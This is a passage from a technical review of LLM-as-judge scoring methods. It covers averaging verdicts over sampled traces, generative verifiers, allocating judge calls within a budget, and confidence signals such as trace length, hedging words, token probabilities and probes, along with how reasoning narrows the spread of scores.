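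Setting the temperature to zero makes a judge look stable without averaging anything. When Feng and colleagues lowered it from 1 to 0 for Qwen3.6-27B, with thinking mode off, the variance between repeated calls fell from 0.354 to 0.006, but the variance between prompt wordings rose from 0.011 to 0.054. Small effects of wording become decisive at temperature 0 because the judge always picks the answer that the wording slightly favours, whereas at temperature 1 it picks that answer only slightly more often.

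### Generative verifiers

Trace averaging with soft scores goes back to *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024). Most trained verifiers at the time were classifiers, which read a solution and output only a number. Zhang and colleagues instead trained Gemma models of 2 to 9 billion parameters to write a verification rationale before giving a score.

For the maths problems, Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the training rationales with access to a reference solution, and the researchers discarded those that reached the wrong verdict. They then fine-tuned the verifier to write a rationale, followed by "Yes" or "No" to whether the answer was correct. Training it to generate correct solutions as well improved its judgement. To score a new solution, they sampled 32 rationales from the verifier and averaged the probability of "Yes" after each. The paper calls this majority voting, although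 the method does not count votes.

The headline results are large. Picking the best of several solutions with this score raised the share of problems solved from 5% to 45.3% on string-manipulation tasks, from 73% to 93.4% on the grade-school maths benchmark GSM8K, and from 28% to 44.6% on the harder MATH benchmark, though the maths verifiers had trained only on grade-school problems. But the starting points are the generator's accuracy with no selection, and any decent verifier would improve on those. Four maths subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, give a fairer comparison:

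| | No selection | Best by classifier | Best by generative verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

Writing several rationales and averaging over them scored 0.5 to 3.5 points higher than the classifier, with larger gains on harder subjects. On GSM8K, averaging over just two sampled rationales was enough to beat a single greedy one at all three model sizes.

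One of the paper's examples shows why relying on a single rationale is risky. A solution to a question about the equation of a line contained an algebra error, and the classifier gave it 0.827. The printed rationale identified the error and ended in "No", but the averaged score was 0.438, so other rationales must have put substantial probability on "Yes". A verifier that sampled only one rationale could have accepted or rejected the solution depending on which one it drew.

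These models are now old, and later work has replaced imitation with reinforcement learning and much longer reasoning. *Heimdall* (Shi and Jin, 2025) rewarded a reasoning model for reaching the right verdict on competition maths solutions. The model's accuracy on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American competition, rose from 62.5% to 94.5% during training. Taking the majority verdict from up to 64 verifications per solution raised this to 97.5%. Shi and Jin also used the 2024 problems to choose the final version of the model, so the 96.0% it reached on the 2025 problems is the safer figure.

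Heimdall prints 1 or 0 at the end of each trace, and its graded score is the average of these verdicts. To choose between final answers, Shi and Jin pool the verdicts on all solutions that reach the same answer and subtract a penalty for small samples:

adjusted score = average verdict − α · ln(NM) / (nM + 1)

N is the number of solutions, M the number of verifications of each, n the number of solutions with that answer, and α the strength of the penalty. With 16 solutions, 16 verifications of each and α = 1, an answer that only one solution reached, with an average verdict of 0.95, has its score reduced to 0.62. An answer that ten solutions reached, with an average verdict of 0.80, is reduced only to 0.77 and so ranks higher. With 16 verifications per solution, this method raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on the 2025 AIME from 54.2% to 70.0%, and to 83.3% with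 more computation. Part of this gain comes from counting how often the solver repeats an answer, which the verifier's verdicts do not reflect.

### Averaging probabilities or counting verdicts

The share of sampled traces that end in "yes" estimates the same s(x) as the average probability, provided that the judge samples its verdict at the temperature used for the probabilities. It is a noisier estimate because each verdict is an extra random draw:

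- Variance of the averaged probability: between-trace variance / K
- Variance of the share of "yes" verdicts: (between-trace variance + within-trace variance) / K

For the first candidate in the example, the two numerators are 0.190 and 0.222, so reading probabilities instead of counting verdicts helps only as much as sampling about 17% more traces. For the second candidate, they are 0.0006 and 0.222, so one probability is as informative as more than 300 verdicts. Reading probabilities is therefore most useful when the judge's probabilities are still far from 0 and 1 at the end of its traces. If they are nearly always close to 0 or 1, counting verdicts loses little. This may be why Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) found in *When To Solve, When To Verify* that counting "Yes" verdicts also worked well for verifiers trained by Zhang and colleagues' method.

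Counting has other drawbacks. K verdicts can produce only K + 1 different scores, so 20 candidates with eight traces each must include ties. Verdict counts also can't separate the two candidates in the example, because each would average two "yes" verdicts in three. If the judge picks its verdict greedily after each sampled trace, the count instead estimates the share of traces that lean towards "yes", which is two thirds for the first candidate and 100% for the second.

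The agreement score is the share of traces that end in the most common verdict. A candidate that every trace rejects therefore gets a perfect 1, the same as one that every trace accepts, so a ranking should use the share of "yes" verdicts instead. The agreement score is also too high in small samples. A judge that is evenly split on a candidate has a true agreement of 0.5, but at least two of any three verdicts match, so the score from three traces is never below 2/3 and averages 0.75.

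Counting matching pairs avoids this inflation. Three verdicts form three pairs, and the expected share of matching pairs for the evenly split judge is exactly 0.5. Feng and colleagues build their estimates from such pairs of distinct calls. In a control that treated identical prompts as different, the uncorrected method gave a prompt effect of 0.041 from two calls per prompt, and the corrected method gave −0.005. The true effect was zero.

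Some traces can count more than others. In *Pause and Reflect*, Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) gave each trace a quality score and weighted its vote by that score, which raised accuracy on GSM8K from 82.3% under plain majority voting to 87.4%. Their traces attempted to solve problems rather than judge candidates, so the gain may not carry over to ranking. A weighted average also no longer estimates how often the judge would say "yes", and it improves on a plain average only if the quality score favours sound traces.

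### What repetition leaves in place

Kwok and colleagues tested repeated evaluation on pairs of Terminal-Bench runs. The accuracy of their soft score rose from 74.7% with one evaluation to 77.5% with 16. Averaging also helped the judge that prints whole-number scores by breaking most of its ties, which fell from 26.7% of pairs to 5.5%.

One soft evaluation reportedly matched 16 discrete ones, but this comparison again gave no credit for ties. If the discrete judge was right on about 74.7% of pairs after 16 evaluations, half credit for the remaining ties would raise its accuracy to about 77.5%, equal to that of the soft score after 16 evaluations.

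The soft score's gain of 2.8 points is modest for 16 times the computation, and most of it came early. The reason is that averaging reduces only the part of the error that varies from trace to trace:

expected squared error = bias² + between-trace variance / K

Bias here is the gap between the judge's long-run average and the score the candidate deserves. With a bias of 0.10 and a standard deviation between traces of 0.30, the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) falls like this:

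| Traces | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Going from one trace to four removes more error than adding another 60. But if a judge never checks the units in a calculation, or favors long answers, every trace will tend to make the same mistake, and the average will converge on a score that includes it. Shi and Jin attribute Heimdall's remaining failures to this kind of bias.

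Bias damages a ranking only when it differs between candidates, as a preference for long answers does. This matters when reading studies that compare judges. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, reports that three judges' scores for the same output had a standard deviation of 0.100 to 0.221, depending on the metric. The standard deviation for one judge over ten runs was 0.043 to 0.054. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), differences between judges accounted for more than 94% of the variance in benchmark results on MT-Bench. Repeating one judge would not remove these differences. But some of them are constant offsets, which would not change the order within either judge's ranking, such as the 0.075 points by which one judge in *MÖVE* scored above another on average.

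Reducing bias requires a different source of information. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) argues that correcting a judge's overall accuracy estimates requires human-labeled examples. Combining judges can also help if they make different mistakes. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) describes Weaver, which combines several weak verifiers, and reports that it outperformed other verification methods by 18.3% on average.

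### Splitting the judgement into criteria

Changing the question is another way to make the errors less alike. Asked whether an agent's run is correct, a judge may fix on whatever is most prominent in the record, such as a cheerful final message, and do so in every trace. Kwok and colleagues therefore asked three narrower questions: whether the run met all the task's requirements, whether the output had the expected form, and whether the logs were free of signs of failure. They averaged the mean scores over all C criteria and K repetitions:

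score = (1 / CK) · Σ over criteria · Σ over repetitions · (mean score)

Each criterion alone gave an accuracy of 75.2% to 76.4%, and the three together gave 78.3%. Combining them takes three times as many evaluations as using one criterion with the same number of repetitions, so averaging may explain some of the gain. But the combined accuracy is also slightly higher than the 77.5% reached with 16 repetitions, which fits the idea that different questions add information that repetition can't.

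An equal average lets a high score on one criterion make up for failure on another. On the 20-point scale, a run with scores of 20, 20 and 8 averages 16 and beats a run with three scores of 15, even if the 8 means it probably missed a requirement. When every requirement is essential, ranking by the lowest of the three scores may work better. Each criterion's score should still be an average over several traces, because the minimum of noisy scores tends to be one that is low by chance.

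### How many traces to sample

When the candidates are answers that a model can generate on demand, more traces compete with more candidates for the same budget. Singhi and colleagues measure the cost of S solutions with V verifications each as:

cost = S · (1 + λV)

Here λ is the length of a verification relative to a solution, which was 2 for their trained verifier. Eight solutions with 32 verifications each therefore use as much compute as 520 solutions with none. The same compute could instead go to self-consistency, which samples many solutions and returns the most common answer without a judge.

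Self-consistency worked better at low compute budgets. With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, verification needed 8 times as much computation to match it and 128 times as much for a 3.8% gain. With QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, verification needed 4 times as much to match it and 16 times as much for a 2.5% gain. Verification helped most on hard problems, where the most common answer is more often wrong. Where verification helped, the best number of solutions grew as the budget to the power 0.57, and the best number of verifications per solution grew as the budget to the power 0.39. With ten times the budget, it is therefore best to generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many verifications per solution.

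Self-consistency needs short final answers that a program can match, so it is no help with essays, search passages or most agent runs. If the set of candidates is fixed, the whole budget can go to traces, and the useful number depends on how much they disagree. Take two candidates whose scores differ by d, each with a between-trace variance of v. For the gap to be at least twice its standard error, each candidate needs:

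K ≥ 8v / d²

If a candidate's score has a variance of 0.04 across traces, telling apart two candidates whose mean scores differ by 0.2 takes 8 traces per candidate, and a difference of 0.1 takes 32. If the variance is 0.001, one trace per candidate is enough for either difference.

Giving every candidate the same number of traces is wasteful when some candidates' scores vary more than others. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) gives each new call to the candidate with the largest variance divided by the number of calls so far, which makes the number of calls proportional to the variance. For example, if three candidates have variances of 0.16, 0.04 and 0.04, the rule divides 24 calls into 16, 4 and 4, and every average has a standard error of 0.10. An equal split of eight calls each leaves the first candidate with a standard error of 0.14, and would need 48 calls in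 total to reduce it to 0.10. In the paper's experiments on human-rated answers, the method needed almost half as many calls as the closest practical alternative for the same worst-case error.

In practice the variances are unknown, so Saha and colleagues begin with a few calls for every candidate and then use a cautious upper estimate of each variance. Otherwise, a candidate whose first three traces happened to agree would never get a fourth. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends the problem to several judges that differ in price and in how noisy they are on each item.

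The method has two limits for ranking. It assumes that a judge's errors average out to zero, so it offers no protection against bias. It also aims to estimate every score well, and will spend heavily on a candidate with erratic scores even when that candidate has no chance of winning. A user who only wants the best candidate can adapt it:

1. Sample four traces for every candidate.
2. Set aside candidates whose average trails the leader's by more than twice the standard error of the difference, using a minimum variance of, say, 0.01 for those whose traces agree closely.
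3. Give each further trace to the remaining candidate with the largest variance divided by its number of traces.
4. Stop when one candidate is left, or when each has about 16 traces, and spend anything left over on another criterion or another judge.

Four and 16 are rough starting points. Testing on a small set of labelled candidates will show whether a particular judge's accuracy is still rising at 16 or stopped improving at two.

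## Confidence signals in the trace and in the model's internal states

Sampling more traces uses more tokens, but a single trace already provides information beyond its verdict, including its length, any phrases such as "I'm not sure", and the probability the model assigned to each token. The judge can also output a confidence rating, and anyone who runs an open model can record its activations, the internal numbers it computes at each token.

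Researchers developed most of these signals to predict whether a solver, meaning a model that answers a question itself, has answered correctly. A judge's soft score instead rates someone else's work. The two are easy to confuse because both are often numbers between 0 and 1.

### From confidence to a ranking

A judge that decides whether a candidate is correct is in effect answering a yes/no question, so a solver's confidence signal can estimate whether its verdict is right. To turn that confidence c into a score for the candidate, the user has to reverse it for rejections:

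s = c if the verdict is "yes", and 1 − c if the verdict is "no"

| Candidate | Verdict | Confidence in the verdict | Soft score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| B | no | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| C | yes | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Ranking by confidence alone would put B second, although the judge rejected it. Signals without a probability scale, such as trace length, also require reversing the order of the rejected candidates. If short traces indicate confidence, the accepted candidates should come first, from shortest trace to longest, followed by the rejected ones from longest to shortest.

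This conversion does not work on a longer scale. If two candidates both get a 3 out of 5 and the judge is less confident about the second, the second could deserve a 2 or a 4, and the confidence does not show which. The mean score avoids this problem because it depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other scores. Confidence signals therefore suit yes/no verdicts and pairwise choices better than ratings.

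A second obstacle is that most tests of solver confidence pool answers to many questions, which can make a signal look better at ranking candidate answers to the same question than it is. In *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined a system in which copies of the model gpt-oss-120b worked together on 4,181 olympiad maths problems. At each turn, every copy gave an answer and a confidence level, and the most confident one spoke next. Over all the answers, confidence had an AUROC of 0.72. Within the 1,184 turns that included both right and wrong answers, a similar measure was only 0.57, where 0.5 means no signal.

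The most confident answer was right 49.7% of the time, compared with 49.0% for a random choice and 54.9% for a perfect choice, which picks a right answer whenever there is one. With Gemma-4-31B as the solver, choosing by confidence was 5.6 points worse than random on one benchmark and 11.2 points worse on another. Jiang and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict correctness. It raised the pooled AUROC to 0.81 but picked a right answer only 49.9% of the time, because its most useful input was the discussion round number, which is the same for every answer in a turn.

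A judge's confidence signals are somewhat more useful for ranking because the judge writes a separate trace about each candidate, so the signals can differ between candidates for the same task. But they can also differ for irrelevant reasons, such as the candidate's length.

### Stated confidence

The simplest signal is a confidence level the model writes after its answer. It adds a few tokens and requires access only to the text. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, by Matsnev (2026), argues that asking for confidence is the only practical option for most agents built on commercial interfaces. These interfaces usually hide token probabilities and activations, and sampling every step of a long run several times is too slow and expensive.

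Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts, all with about 32 billion parameters. The models answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets and chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models did better on every confidence measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. Two of the six, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, have identical figures throughout the main results, which looks like a copying error, so the count deserves some caution. The AUROC for two of the other pairs was:

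| | Trivia (TriviaQA) | Maths (MMLU-Pro) | Hard non-maths questions (SuperGPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 0.769 | 0.806 | 0.522 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen (reasoning) | 0.782 | 0.842 | 0.537 |
| GLM-4 | 0.675 | 0.794 | 0.516 |
| GLM-Z1 (reasoning) | 0.777 | 0.783 | 0.572 |

For the Qwen pair, reasoning improved calibration much more than ranking. On trivia, calibration error fell from 0.129 to 0.042, but AUROC rose by only 0.013. On the hard non-maths questions, all four models were close to chance.

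The content of the trace affects the quality of stated confidence. When Yoon and colleagues made R1-Distill-Qwen answer trivia questions without reasoning, the AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.782 to 0.689. Removing only the passages in which it considered alternatives or backtracked gave 0.734. Removing only its explicit discussion of confidence gave 0.763, so thinking about the question seems to help more than thinking about confidence.

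A related method asks the model whether its finished answer is correct and takes the score from the probabilities of "yes" and "no", as with a yes/no judge. *The Cost of Reasoning* tested this on vision-language models and got mixed results after the models had reasoned, while agreement between sampled answers remained reliable.

Stated confidence is also a printed number, so it produces ties for the same reason that verdicts do. Qwen2.5-Instruct stated either 85% or 95% confidence for over 80% of the trivia questions. In the olympiad experiment, about a third of the comparisons between a right and a wrong answer were ties. A user who adds stated confidence to break ties may still have ties unless they average it over several traces.

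A score this coarse can still have a good AUROC. When Yoon and colleagues removed phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" from R1-Distill-Qwen's traces, its AUROC on trivia rose from 0.782 to 0.837, even though the model now used almost only two confidence levels, 65% and 95%. Those levels separated right answers from wrong ones quite well, but they would leave most of 20 candidates tied.

A single confidence number can also mix different kinds of doubt. An agent may be unsure because a task is difficult or because the request is ambiguous, so Matsnev asked for a separate number for each. The tests used simulated household tasks, half of which lacked necessary details. Averaged over five models, using separate numbers raised the F1 score for asking for clarification at the right times by 73% compared with using a single number. Similarly, a judge with a vague rubric may be unsure what the rubric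 means. That doubt is no reason to prefer one candidate to another, so asking about it separately might make the remaining confidence more useful for ranking.

### Trace length

Solvers tend to write more when they are making mistakes, so a short trace is weak evidence of a right answer. The score is the negative of the token count, which needs no extra model calls and no change to the prompt.

In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) tested six reasoning models built on Qwen2.5 on ten question sets. On average, trace length had an AUROC within two or three points of stated confidence. For OpenThinker2-32B, the AUROC of trace length averaged 0.73 and ranged from 0.62 on SuperGPQA to 0.81 on TriviaQA.

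Devic and colleagues tested two possible explanations for this result. The first is that hard questions need longer traces, but length still predicted correctness among maths questions of similar difficulty. The second is that GRPO divides the training signal for each answer by the answer's length, so a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token. A version of GRPO without this division produced about the same effect. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average AUROC for length was 0.558 before GRPO, 0.585 after ordinary GRPO and 0.591 after the corrected version.

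Devic and colleagues also concluded that length becomes informative only after training for reasoning. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found otherwise after having eight open models, four of them reasoning models, each answer 1,171 problems eight times. On MATH-500, a set of open-ended maths problems, length had an average AUROC of 0.872 for the reasoning models and 0.878 for the others. Althoubi attributes the disagreement to question format. For length, AUROC ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended maths, but from 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple choice, where response length varies less.

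Trace length also became a weaker signal of correctness when Althoubi moved from MATH-500 to four other benchmarks, with AUROC falling by between 0.079 and 0.220 for all eight models. Two of those benchmarks are multiple choice, so part of the drop may reflect the format. *U-Space* (2026) pooled three models on four benchmarks and found that the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one. But the two distributions overlapped heavily, so comparing the lengths of two traces is a weak guide to which one is right.

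All of these results are about solvers. A judge's trace is likely to grow with the candidate as well, because a ten-page proof takes longer to check than a one-page proof even if both are correct. A user could correct for this by fitting the usual trace length for candidates of each size and scoring only the difference:

excess length = log(trace tokens) − a − b · log(candidate tokens)

Here a and b come from an ordinary regression on past judgements. Even then, a correct but unusual solution may need a long check, which would lower its score.

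### Hedging words

Another option is to count words that express doubt. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, divide the number of hedging phrases h, such as "maybe", by the number of checking phrases v, such as "let me check":

hedge-to-verify ratio = h / (v + 1)

A trace with six hedges scores 6 if it has no checks and 1 if it has five. The idea is that doubt matters less if the model then checks its work. The method needs 90 traces from a particular model, but no labels, to find the phrases that model uses.

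Pandey and colleagues tested seven reasoning models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. The ratio had an average AUROC of 0.751, compared with 0.745 for stated confidence and 0.696 for trace length. Traces without any hedging were especially reliable, with 96.1% ending in a right answer. But they made up only a quarter of all traces, ranging from 53% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to under 1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These traces all have a ratio of zero, so candidates from a model like Claude Sonnet 4.6 would often tie.

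Hedge counts may mostly measure trace length, since longer traces tend to contain more of every word. In Althoubi's experiment, the number of hedges in Qwen3-8B's answers to MATH-500 had an AUROC of 0.807. After Althoubi removed the part of the count that length predicts, the AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than chance. Devic and colleagues found that counting a single word, often "maybe", gave an average AUROC of 0.724 for OpenThinker2, almost the same as trace length gave. Even that figure is inflated, because they chose the best word for each question set after seeing the results.

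The hedge-to-verify ratio may avoid some of this problem because checking phrases also become more common as traces grow. On full traces, it averaged 0.767, against 0.674 for length. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) offers a more direct test, comparing right and wrong answers while holding the model, question and trace length constant. On H-ARC, a set of abstract puzzles, wrong answers contained about 0.4 more hedges per 1,000 characters. In a second task, the estimated difference was larger but so uncertain that it could easily have been zero. Holding the question constant makes this evidence more relevant to ranking than a pooled AUROC, but it suggests at most a modest signal.

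One retrieval study found no signal in the wording of answers. In *Anchored Confabulation*, Lathkar (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer questions using ordinary search, then tried to predict which answers would improve with a more resource-intensive search over a graph of facts. Scores based on the answers' wording had an AUC of 0.483, about chance, and a rank correlation of −0.006 with the outcome. Lathkar's explanation is that wording reflects the style of an answer more than gaps in the model's knowledge. The study scored answers rather than reasoning traces and predicted the relative success of two search methods. It therefore provides little direct evidence about traces, but it shows that a plausible measure of doubt can fail on a new task.

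In the same study, GPT-4o's rating of its own confidence was a stronger signal than its wording, with an AUC of 0.684 against 0.564 on 160 questions that required three facts, one of which was supplied. Unexpectedly, the higher ratings went to questions where the ordinary search did worse. A user who trusted the confident answers would have kept the ones that most needed replacing, so users need labelled examples to check a signal's direction as well as its strength.

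Hedges are harder to interpret in a judge's trace, because a word search doesn't show what a hedge refers to. "The author may have forgotten a case" criticises the candidate, "I may be wrong about this" expresses doubt about the verdict, and a quoted "maybe" comes from the candidate's text. Anyone using hedging to rank candidates would at least need to remove quotations first.

### Token probabilities along the trace

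A model's uncertainty at each step of its reasoning may be more informative than the words it chose. The usual measure is entropy, H = −Σ p(v) · log p(v), which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, use only the k most probable tokens at each position:

token confidence = −(1/k) · Σ log p(j)

Despite the minus sign, a high value indicates certainty, because the less likely tokens among the top k then have tiny probabilities. With k = 4 and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, token confidence is 3.46. If all four are 0.25, it is 1.39.

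The next step is to reduce thousands of these values to one number. An average over the whole trace can hide a short passage where the reasoning broke down. Fu and colleagues therefore also average over sliding windows of up to 2,048 tokens and take the mean of the least confident 10%. Another measure, tail confidence, averages only the last 2,048 tokens, because a trace that starts well can still go wrong near the end.

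They used these measures to improve majority voting by solvers, with 512 traces per question. The table shows four of their 14 combinations of model and benchmark. HMMT, like AIME, is a maths competition.

| | Majority vote | Votes weighted by average confidence | Only the top 10% by tail confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 69.9% | 83.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
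| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Weighting the votes by average confidence never changed accuracy by more than 0.4 points. Keeping only the tenth of votes with the highest tail confidence raised accuracy in 11 of the 14 cases, sometimes by a lot, and lowered it in the other three.

Discarding 90% of the traces makes sense only when there are many. It leaves about 51 traces out of 512, but only one or two out of the 16 that a judge might write about a candidate, which would undo most of the benefit of averaging. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used 128 traces per question and found that the measures from Fu and colleagues barely changed the result of majority voting unless the filter was this strict. The paper's own method, which learns a score from the sequence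 of confidence values, was the most accurate on all three benchmarks.

*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) also treats uncertainty as a curve, and uses its shape to predict whether the final answer is correct. On average, uncertainty fell during both right and wrong traces, and the two curves overlapped but separated in some stretches. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) compares the solver with a second model and counts the tokens at which the two diverge. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, 97–99% of traces with no such tokens were right, compared with 24–29% of those with 11 or more. When the count was divided by trace length, accuracy still fell from 97–99% to 45–54% as the result rose, so the measure reflects more than length. It requires running a second model over every trace.

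Length can affect any of these scores. *U-Space* lengthened traces without adding information that should change the model's certainty, and two uncertainty measures moved in opposite directions because they combine the tokens differently. For example, a sum of uncertainties grows with every extra token, whereas confident filler lowers an average. For OpenThinker2, the probability of the whole sequence had an average AUROC of 0.744, little better than the 0.728 that Devic and colleagues got by counting tokens.

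Copied text is usually easy to predict, so a judge that quotes long passages from a candidate will probably have high average confidence however it rates them. Leaving quotations out of the average, or using only the sentences just before the verdict, should reduce this effect. For the many judge traces shorter than 2,048 tokens, the window would cover the entire trace. The method needs probabilities for every token of the trace, and Pandey and colleagues note that commercial reasoning interfaces do not provide them.

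### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts correctness or quality from a model's activations. At a chosen layer and token, the model's internal state is a vector h, often with several thousand entries. A linear probe gives each entry a weight and turns the total into a score:

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

To build one for a judge, a user would:

1. Run the judge on candidates with known quality and save h at the same point each time, such as the last token before the verdict.
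2. Fit the weights w and the constant b, with a penalty on large weights, because there are often more weights than labelled examples.
3. Choose the layer and the strength of the penalty on tasks that played no part in the fitting.
4. Test the finished probe on a third set of tasks.

Scoring a new candidate then takes one multiplication per entry, which is negligible next to running the judge. Most of the effort goes into obtaining the labels, and the user needs access to the model's activations.

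The labels also determine what the probe measures. If they record whether a solver answered correctly, the probe estimates the solver's confidence. If they record the quality of candidates that a judge has read, it gives a graded opinion of the candidates. For ranking, the user can train directly on pairs of candidates for the same task by minimising:

loss = log(1 + exp(−w · (h_better − h_worse)))

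Subtracting one vector from the other cancels anything that adds the same amount to both, such as a general effect of the task's difficulty. The probe therefore avoids the weakness of the classifier in the olympiad experiment, which could improve its score by separating easy tasks from hard ones.

Girrbach and colleagues trained linear probes on judges' activations at the position of the rating. They found the probes useful mainly when the output probabilities were poorly calibrated, while probability-weighted scores correlated best with single ratings. If the probabilities are available, the probability-weighted score is therefore the sensible first choice, since it needs no labels.

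Evidence from solvers suggests that probes do not always transfer well. Althoubi fitted a probe to the last token of solvers' answers on MATH-500, and the probe's AUROC fell on the other benchmarks for six of the eight models. A probe may pick up features that accompany quality in its training data, such as a familiar topic or format, but that may be absent in other data.

### Combining the signals

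Combining signals can help when they fail on different answers. Devic and colleagues rescaled stated confidence and trace length to the same mean and spread, then subtracted length from confidence. For the 32-billion-parameter models, the combined score was the best method in 110 of 120 comparisons. Pandey and colleagues subtracted the hedge-to-verify ratio from stated confidence and reached an average AUROC of 0.790, which was not significantly better than the 0.775 they got from length and stated confidence.

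Extra signals seem to add less once a user has several samples. Althoubi fitted a combination of six signals on MATH-500. On the other four benchmarks, its average AUROC was 0.0003 lower than that of agreement between the eight sampled answers. Althoubi also used confidence signals to weight votes between answers. Weighted voting was not significantly better than a plain majority vote in any of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, and the two chose the same answer 98.5% of the time.

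The first three AUROC figures in the table below are directly comparable because they come from the same 21 tests by Pandey and colleagues. All the figures describe solvers' confidence in their own answers. The last column gives the main concern when a judge ranks other models' work.

| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost | Evidence from solvers | Main concern for ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few tokens | AUROC 0.745 | Many ties, and only 0.57 within turns for Jiang and colleagues |
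| Trace length | The trace or a summary of it | None | AUROC 0.696 | Longer candidates need longer checks |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio | The text of the trace | 90 unlabelled traces per model | AUROC 0.751 | Many scores of zero, and hedges may refer to the candidate |
| Token confidence | Probabilities for every token of the trace | Very little | Keeping the top 10% of traces helped in 11 of 14 cases for Fu and colleagues | Quotations can raise the score |
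| Probe | Activations | Labelled examples and training | Weaker on new benchmarks for six of eight models tested by Althoubi | May need new labels for each kind of task |

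## When reasoning removes the differences between candidates

A judge that reasons before its verdict often ranks candidates worse than one that gives its verdict immediately. Much of the problem seems to arise at the score position, because the judge has usually already stated a conclusion in its trace, and the probabilities of the verdict tokens mostly reflect that conclusion.

Jedidi and colleagues give an example from search in which the query was "how to help a jammed finger". The passage compared jammed fingers with broken ones and briefly mentioned that a splint can treat both. A 7-billion-parameter reranker that answers without reasoning gave the passage a score of 0.374, which is plausible for a partial answer. A matching reranker that reasons first produced a trace that described the passage as "somewhat relevant" and listed icing and elevation as missing, but ended with "Therefore,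 the answer is true." Its score was 0.999, which does not reflect the reservations in the trace.

### How a trace settles the verdict

When a reasoning trace ends with "Therefore, the answer is true", the verdict that follows is almost always "true". The probability of "true" is then close to 1, whether the passage answers the query fully or barely touches on it. Without a trace, this probability reflects the judge's confidence that the passage is relevant, but after a trace it mostly reflects whether "true" is consistent with what the judge has just written. *The Cost of Reasoning* calls this implicit answer conditioning.

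Training can make the effect stronger. Rerankers usually learn from yes/no labels by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct label. Suppose that 37% of passages like the one about fingers have the label "true", and that a reranker can't tell which ones. If it gives them all a probability p, its average loss is:

−0.37 · log p − 0.63 · log(1 − p)

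If 37% of similar query-candidate pairs are labeled "yes", the expected cross-entropy loss is lowest when the reranker predicts p = 0.37 for them, so a reranker that answers directly can learn graded scores even from yes/no labels. A reranker trained on reasoning traces has the trace's conclusion in its context before it predicts the label. If the training traces nearly always agree with their labels, copying the conclusion brings the loss close to zero, and training does not reward a finer score.

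The judge's uncertainty then shows up mainly in which trace it writes. For example, its traces might accept one passage 60% of the time and another 37% of the time, always ending with a probability near 0 or 1. With one trace per passage, the first passage gets a clearly higher score 38% of the time and the second 15% of the time. In the other 47% of cases, both traces reach the same conclusion, and the order depends on tiny differences, such as 0.999 against 0.998, which may come more from the wording of each trace's last sentence than from the passages.

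### Narrower distributions in general-purpose judges

Judges not specially trained for ranking also give less graded scores when they reason. Wang and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and measured the standard deviation of each score distribution. When GPT-4o scored single answers on RewardBench, the average standard deviation fell from 0.103 without reasoning to 0.039 after it, or from 0.8 to 0.3 points on their nine-point scale. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.101 to 0.060. Reasoning narrowed the distributions in all 12 combinations of model, task and dataset that they measured.

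Removing the reasoning improved the accuracy of the mean score much more than that of the printed verdict. The table shows the change in RewardBench accuracy, in percentage points, when the judges scored single answers without reasoning first.

| Judge | Printed verdict | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.6 | +6.6 |
| Mistral-7B | +2.3 | +8.3 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | +1.7 | +10.6 |
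| Average | +1.4 | +6.5 |

The three small judges gained 2.8 to 11.4 points of accuracy on MT-Bench when they scored directly instead of reasoning first. The effect on GPT-4o is small, and on MT-Bench its mean was slightly more accurate with reasoning (83.6% against 83.2%).

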